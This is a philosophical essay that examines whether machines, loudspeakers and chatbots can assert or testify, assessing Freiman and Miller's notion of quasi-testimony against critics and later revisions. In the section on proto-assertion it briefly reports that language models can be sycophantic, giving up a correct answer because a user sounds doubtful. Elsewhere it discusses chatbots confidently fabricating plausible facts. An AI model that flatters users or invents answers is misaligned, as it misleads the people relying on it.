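With that change, the clause still excludes something. A loudspeaker in a play set in an airport might produce the same sentence in the same voice, also by design, but nobody in the audience could complain that there was no flight. The definition does not explain why the norm applies to the loudspeaker in the terminal and not to the one on the stage. Nickel's appeal to a machine's function, and to its designers' awareness of that function, could explain the difference. The norm would then depend on people again, which Freiman and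 Miller could probably accept.

### The airport argument

Freiman and Miller argue for calling these outputs assertions mainly by comparing two announcements. In the first, an employee says over a loudspeaker that flight 212 will leave from gate 14, which is plainly an assertion. Later, a computer produces the same words over the same loudspeaker. The message has the same function and feels the same to passengers, and their knowledge of the gate is explained in the same way. Freiman and Miller therefore ask why only the employee's announcement should be an assertion.

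Christopher Green made a related argument in 2010. Suppose two beliefs have the same content and epistemic status, come from the same cognitive ability and feel the same to the believer. Green held that either both are based on testimony or neither is, and that a separate category for machines is unnecessary.

But Green's argument is about how to classify the passengers' beliefs, whereas Freiman and Miller want to classify what the computer does. If a station clerk always murmured the correct departure times in his sleep, a regular traveller on the next bench could learn them by listening, much as if the clerk were awake, but the clerk wouldn't be asserting anything. Freiman and Miller can reply that sleep-talking doesn't have the function of informing anyone. That reply is fair, but it makes their argument depend heavily on function, which Green and Michel accuse them of taking for granted.

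### Almotahari's dilemma

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) disputes the claim that passengers get knowledge in the same way from the computer as from the employee. He reserves "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge. It is clearest when everything goes well, for example when you ask a friend where the post office is, and she considers what you want to find out, cares about getting it right for you, and tells you. Almotahari calls her attitude discursive respect, a disposition to give your conversational goal proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Following Paul Grice, who analysed conversation as a cooperative activity, he argues that speakers need this respect to cooperate. Since the best assertions pass on knowledge through cooperation, he concludes that anything incapable of cooperating cannot assert.

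Almotahari argues that language models have no discursive respect for us, because if they did, we would have to return it. Someone who benefits from a partner's respect in a joint project without returning it is "mooching". You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk off while she is in mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the tab while it is answering.

This creates a dilemma for Freiman and Miller. If quasi-assertion needs cooperation to pass on knowledge, language models can't do it. If it doesn't, it passes on knowledge in a fundamentally different way from human assertion. Almotahari rejects a possible reply, that machines have "quasi-respect", arguing that anything with the same significance as respect would also have to be reciprocated.

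That we owe a chatbot nothing seems a weak reason to conclude that it doesn't respect us. Almotahari himself suggests that we owe discursive respect to those whom disrespect can harm. If so, closing the tab is unobjectionable because the chatbot can't be harmed, whether or not it gives weight to what its user wants to know. He also allows that an adult can respect a small child in conversation without the child having to reciprocate, so those who receive respect don't always have to return it.

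A defender of the chapter could instead grant that the computer doesn't cooperate and ask whether the employee does. Almotahari makes an exception for a person's "robotic performance of a mindless task", and reading gate changes off a screen to three hundred strangers comes close to that. He could say that a bored employee is still able to cooperate, which is all his premises require. But an ability she isn't using doesn't explain how the passengers learn the gate, so the explanation could be the same for her and the computer.

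This defence works only for routine announcements. When a traveller asks a clerk which train will get her to a wedding on time, the clerk's concern for what she needs may well help her get a useful answer, and a recorded message has nothing comparable to that concern.

### Quasi-trust

A passenger who relies on a gate announcement thinks that it will be right and that it ought to be. Freiman and Miller call this reliance quasi-trust because it rests on normative expectations as well as a track record. They think quasi-trust preserves Wheeler's distinction between trust and mere reliance without requiring that the machine be able to deceive.

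Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, distinguishes trust in people from trust in objects and argues that generative AI deserves neither. A person who fails you betrays your trust, whereas a parachute that fails disappoints your expectations without betraying you. To deserve the trust we give people, an informant must at least present what she believes. In Pritchard's discussion of Lackey's creationist teacher, the pupils can and should rely on her, but a pupil who gave up creationism because of her lessons would feel betrayed on learning that she had never believed them. The teacher's testimony therefore seems to lack trustworthiness as well as belief. Pritchard thinks generative AI doesn't understand its outputs and so can't present them as what it believes, which makes it no more a candidate for this kind of trust than a thermometer.

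An object deserves trust only if it is safe, meaning it could not easily fail. A parachute might open 99 per cent of the time and yet have a flaw that nearly keeps it shut every time. Pritchard would call it reliable but unsafe, and says the same of generative AI, which is usually right but can easily fabricate an answer. If that is correct, people can't get knowledge from generative AI simply by trusting it, but they can by checking its answers.

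Quasi-trust doesn't fit neatly into either of Pritchard's categories. It doesn't require the machine to believe anything, but normative expectations alone don't separate it from trust in an object, because a skydiver also thinks that a parachute ought to open. Quasi-trust must be distinctive because its expectations resemble those we have of someone who tells us things. Even then, it may really be trust in people. A caller who learns that her place in the queue was invented will probably feel cheated by the company, not the recording. Freiman now traces both trust in such machines and responsibility for their output to the people and institutions behind them.

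Pritchard's argument does not refute the definition of quasi-assertion, because a quasi-assertion can invite trust without deserving it, just as gossips make many assertions that nobody should trust. The argument does make it harder to extend the airport comparison to chatbots. If users have to check a chatbot's answer to gain knowledge from it, but can simply take a competent clerk's word, then the two cases need different explanations of how users get knowledge.

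### What "quasi" means

Freiman and Miller explain the prefix "quasi-" as if a quasi-assertion were a kind of assertion, in the way that an electric guitar is a kind of guitar and a toy that only looks like a guitar is not. They write that "while instruments assert or testify, they do so differently from humans". Williams and Bayne accordingly take quasi-testimony to be a species of testimony. They contrast it with their own proto-assertion, which is to full assertion roughly what toddling is to walking. Green and Michel also take quasi-assertion to be a type of assertion, and ask why the extra term is needed if the loudspeaker's announcement simply counts as an assertion.

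Yet Freiman and Miller also ask why these outputs are quasi-testimony "rather than genuine testimony", which suggests that the outputs are not testimony, just as toy guitars are not guitars. Their definition has the same problem, since it requires the output to resemble testimony, and we would not define a kind of guitar by its resemblance to guitars.

The airport argument makes sense only if quasi-assertions are assertions, because it is meant to show that the computer's announcement is an assertion if the employee's is. If quasi-assertions were not assertions, Fricker could accept the whole account and still call the announcements "fake testimony". Freiman and Miller should therefore have contrasted quasi-testimony with human testimony, not with genuine testimony. They would still have a reason to keep the prefix "quasi-", because they list several differences between how people and machines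 assert, but they say that those differences reflect the technology of the time.

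## Whether the account fits language models

Suppose a traveller in Leeds asks a general-purpose chatbot when the last train to York leaves. It answers, "The last train to York leaves at 23:15." In fact the last train leaves at 22:45, and she misses it.

Most of the definition of quasi-assertion fits this answer easily. The answer is linguistic, and it reads like a message from a helpful clerk. As Freiman points out, ChatGPT displays its words gradually, as though somebody were typing them. The answer is false, but it can still be a quasi-assertion if the norm for telling people things only has to apply to it, even if the answer breaks that norm. The traveller's annoyance suggests that the norm does apply.

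Freiman and Miller's design condition is the hardest part of the account to apply to language models. It requires that the makers designed the machine to produce "this output" in a way that resembles testimony. The makers trained the model to answer questions in general, but nobody designed the sentence about the 23:15, and the makers would have preferred a different answer.

The clause can't mean that somebody must design each sentence, because that would exclude the chapter's own examples. A camera's engineers didn't choose the date on a particular holiday photograph, but they chose the format and could list in advance everything the camera might print. The same is true of a train announcement that Freiman describes, which has blanks for the station, the platform and the number of minutes. A chatbot's makers have no such list. Before the traveller asks, they can't say whether she will get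 a time, a whole timetable or advice to check the operator's website.

The obvious repair is to let the design cover a general kind of output, such as helpful answers to questions. A slow wristwatch still tells the time by design, though nobody designed it to show the wrong time. The answer about the York train looks like a similar failure.

This seems right, but it means that the clause rules out less. If the traveller had asked for a short story set in Leeds, the same chatbot might have produced the same sentence through the same general design, and she could not have complained that it was false. Williams and Bayne observe that people worry less about a chatbot's false statements when the prompt asks for fiction. An airport installs a loudspeaker for one purpose, whereas a chatbot's users change its purpose from one request to the next. So the answer has to be distinguished from the story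 by the norm clause, and the same problem arises here as with the loudspeaker on the stage.

### The four differences

Freiman and Miller list four differences between human and machine assertion, as things stood in 2020.

Freiman and Miller thought that machines could not be playful. Their example is a flight attendant who warns that anyone caught smoking in the lavatory will have to leave the aircraft immediately. Passengers recognise the joke, but machines could not yet make or understand one like it. Language models now do both, and the chapter did not require the jokes to be good. Freiman's 2024 list of uses for ChatGPT includes writing love songs, and Williams and Bayne note that chatbots appear to engage in play and pretence as well as stating facts.

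Freiman and Miller also described machine assertion as "prescripted and context restricted". Duplex could book a table, but it probably could not have answered an unrelated question. Programs in Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it, still relied on changing the subject or pretending not to understand.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges converse with a person and a machine for five minutes and then say which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such short chats are a very simple version of the test, in which human judges do badly. When Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing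 Test*, removed the time limit, only one participant mistook the model for a person. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, which was expected to be harder for a model. But over 36 games the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

These results conflict about whether models can pass for people, but none supports the claim about scripts. Even Temtsin's participants needed more than five minutes to identify the model, whereas one odd question would probably have exposed Duplex. Ordinary use is better evidence, because models handle requests that nobody scripted. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, for example, Bell (2026) describes a scientist who asks Google's Gemini to summarise research on an unfamiliar topic and to suggest improvements to a draft, and who also chats with it about the work as if with a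 lab mate.

The difference between human and computer errors has held up better. In 2009 an automatic system charged a driver US$81 billion for a tank of petrol, and he had to argue with a human representative for about fifteen minutes to get the charge corrected. Freiman and Miller explain that small errors in a computer's input can cause huge errors in its output because it doesn't check whether the result makes sense. They also describe Luke, who has never been abroad. When he phones his credit card company to have his card opened for foreign use, an algorithm flags this as unusual for him and blocks the card.

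A current chatbot would easily identify a US$81 billion petrol bill as a mistake. Its own characteristic mistakes are plausible, like the nonexistent 23:15 train to York. A clerk can misremember a timetable too, but she can often tell that she is unsure and say so. Models of a few years ago also retained some of the old sensitivity to input. Williams and Bayne call their ability to reason about minds "at best brittle", drawing on studies that included one in which trivial changes to puzzles about other people's beliefs made the models fail. So machines still err differently from people, but no longer mainly in the way the chapter describes. The newer errors are also more dangerous to someone who relies on the machine, because they are harder to spot than an absurd bill.

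The remaining difference is that human testimony comes from someone with moral worth. Freiman and Miller connect this with a debate in postmodern ethics about how to act rightly if there are no moral truths. One proposal treats responding to testimony, especially that of victims, as a basic moral demand. Michal Givoni objects that this is naive, because testimony can manipulate and mislead. Freiman and Miller think it matters in this debate whether a person or a machine is speaking. If a chatbot invents a first-person account of torture, there is no victim for readers to wrong by ignoring it.

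Philosophers still dispute whether any machine has moral worth. Bell assumes that current systems have no mental states, but accepts that nobody can be certain they lack consciousness and notes that some philosophers are optimistic even about present-day AI. Almotahari denies that language models have the relevant moral standing, and he thinks that building a machine that can give its word is no easier than building one that has such standing. On his view, a lack of moral standing is a reason to deny that a machine asserts at all, whereas for Freiman and Miller it only distinguishes the machine's assertions from ours. Their treatment seems more plausible for train times, since the traveller wanted to know when the train left and it is hard to see how her informant's moral worth would have helped her find out.

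### The forecast

Freiman and Miller predicted that these differences were "here to stay" as long as the machines remained digital and ran code, even with much faster processors and much larger storage. As written, the prediction was wrong, because language models are digital and run code but can be playful and move between contexts without a script.

Freiman and Miller make an exception for a change in the machines' "operating principles", and a defender could say that learning from data is such a change. In a conventional program, somebody writes the rules that produce the output. A language model's code mostly does arithmetic with a vast set of numbers, which come from training on text rather than from a programmer. Freiman and Miller often seem to have conventional programs in mind, as when they say that a computer would not notice that an amount was absurd "unless explicitly programmed"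 to do so.

Freiman and Miller define keeping the same operating principles as remaining digital and running code. Learning from data was not new in 2020, since Google had already trained Duplex on recorded phone conversations. If their forecast covered only machines whose every response a programmer had specified, it would be little more than a claim that scripted machines will stay scripted.

Freiman and Miller admitted that they might turn out to be wrong, as Descartes had. He thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words into a sensible reply to whatever anyone said to it, which is close to their own claim about scripts. They wrote that if machines came to make unscripted, playful assertions, transcend context, monitor their errors intelligently or develop a consciousness that gave them moral worth, "we will need to rethink the notion of quasi-testimony", and Freiman has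 since done so twice.

### Freiman's revisions

The first revision, which Freiman (2023) proposes in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, concerns the beliefs people get from machines. When a green light on a phone charger leads you to believe that the battery is full, philosophers call your belief instrument-based and assess it by asking whether the light and your eyes are reliable. That approach barely covers beliefs that come from sentences. Testimony-based beliefs do come from sentences, but the usual theories of them assume a human speaker. Freiman therefore introduces "technology-based beliefs" for what people come to believe from a machine's sentences.

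He considers whether a chatbot's answer might instead be the group testimony of everyone whose writing is in its training data. He rejects this partly because those people lacked the necessary intention. For example, someone who posted a York timetable online years ago did not intend to tell the traveller about tonight's train.

Freiman also declines to extend the concept of testimony to machines, which is a considerable retreat from the chapter. He thinks extending it would force philosophers to revise other concepts that they currently understand in human terms, such as trust and knowledge, and he prefers to add a new concept rather than change the old ones.

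His 2024 concept, AI-testimony, has three conditions:

- the output states a proposition, or people can infer one from it;
- an AI generates the output and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved;
- the person who receives it experiences it much as she would experience a human being's testimony, which is a matter of degree.

The answer about the York train meets all three, and the problem about design doesn't arise. The new concept also covers some non-linguistic signals that the chapter excluded, such as a robot's "okay" gesture.

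However, Freiman's account excludes prerecorded announcements and a defibrillator's spoken instruction to attach its pads. An announcement that an algorithm assembles from a template can be AI-testimony, but a recording of the same sentence cannot, even though passengers may be unable to hear any difference. Freiman can't rely on the airport argument here, because it infers sameness of kind from sameness of function, experience and explanation. He now classifies outputs partly by how they were produced, as Fricker did when she called station announcements fake testimony.

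Freiman has also dropped the norm clause, because he now directs all such assessment at the people and institutions behind the machine. This weakens his formal definition, under which a person obtains knowledge through AI-testimony if the output meets the three conditions and is true. Suppose the chatbot had guessed 22:45 and happened to be right. Taken literally, the definition implies that the traveller would then have known when her train left, which few epistemologists would accept. Freiman may have meant only to define which knowledge comes from AI-testimony, leaving others to say what makes it knowledge. Even so, the new definition contains no norm, such as "say only what you know", that the lucky guess would violate.

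### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots are proto-asserters because assertion requires several abilities and chatbots have some of them, at least in part.

Williams and Bayne argue that a blind person can partly understand the word "red" through its connections with other words, and that a language model may do the same. On belief, they cite experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns in two models' internal activity that tracked whether statements were true. When the experimenters altered that activity, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots probably have states somewhat like beliefs. They regard the chatbots' mixed record on sanctions as another sign of proto-assertion.

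In their view, quasi-testimony differs from this, partly because it is meant to be a kind of testimony proper. They also note that the chapter's definition covers only how an output seems to people and whether it conforms to basic norms, such as tracking the truth. The definition may therefore suit loudspeakers and timestamps, but it doesn't capture what is distinctive about chatbots.

The complaint about chatbots is a good one. The traveller can ask where the 23:15 came from, and the chatbot may offer reasons or withdraw the claim when she pastes in the timetable. A timestamp can't do either, yet the chapter puts both in the same class. But not every withdrawal shows progress towards assertion. Language models can be sycophantic, as Bell mentions, and a chatbot that abandons a correct time because the user sounds doubtful isn't responding to a reason.

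Green and Michel doubt that anything can be an assertion in part or to some degree. The example of the toddler who answers "zoo!" is a fair reply, because it would be odd to insist that she starts asserting things on a particular day.

A recent experiment bears on how well models grasp the norms of assertion. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that such a sentence may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something presents you as believing it. The models largely recognised that the sentences were odd, but they were much more accepting if the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. With the models' reasoning mode on, reading from the worksheet raised acceptance by 53 percentage points on average, compared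 with 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

The researchers then asked each model what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she had said the odd sentence. The answers often conflicted, with many models accepting as possible situations in which, by their own earlier ratings, Robin would not have said it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a rule about such sentences but don't derive it from what assertion requires of a speaker.

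Since the models were judging Robin, the experiment doesn't show whether their own statements match anything they believe. But it suggests that the models only partly grasp the norms of assertion, as Williams and Bayne would expect. Most of the 12 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the researchers acknowledge that larger proprietary ones may behave differently.

### Doubts about new concepts

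Bell objects to coining concepts for AI, and gives quasi-testimony as one example. If two chatbots give different times for the last train, the traveller wants to know which to believe, and learning that both have produced AI-testimony doesn't help.

Bell also thinks that definitions can leave out interesting cases. For example, a student has several language models each write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one of the essays and hands it in. The professor realises that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because a human selected the essay, it might not count as AI-testimony. The chapter's older definition handles this case better, since it has no condition about human involvement.

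Bell would rather treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while accepting that they probably aren't. The method comes from Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science. If certain features of human testifiers explain why we should rely on them, and AI systems have similar features, we can conclude that we should rely on AI systems too, unless a known difference undermines the analogy. People choosing between human experts consider track records, possible bias and whether other experts agree, so the traveller should consider similar things about chatbots.

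This is sensible advice, but the hard part is spotting the differences that get in the way. Agreement between two chatbots means little if both learned from the same outdated web page. Bell's objection also doesn't quite address the chapter's question, which is whether machines can assert, not which of them to trust. Bell suspects that theorists invented concepts like pseudotestimony, and that there may be no fact about them to discover. That is harder to say of assertion, since people distinguished telling from guessing and joking long before philosophers had theories about it.

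Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can testify and argues that this makes the concept of quasi-testimony unnecessary.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) proposes, more radically, that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless and that users make believe a character is speaking. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, thought his secretary was deluded when she confided in the program and asked him to leave the room. Mallory instead compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. People can still learn facts through make-believe, much as they can learn where the town of Crotone is by picturing Italy as a boot. But Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's view, a chatbot differs from a pocket calculator only in being a more convincing prop, when its abilities really are closer to a human speaker's than a calculator's are.

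In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues that machine outputs satisfy different accounts of assertion to different degrees, and he declines to choose a single account. On this view, the chatbot may have asserted, in one sense but not another, that the train left at 23:15, and people who disagree about whether it asserted this may have different senses in mind.
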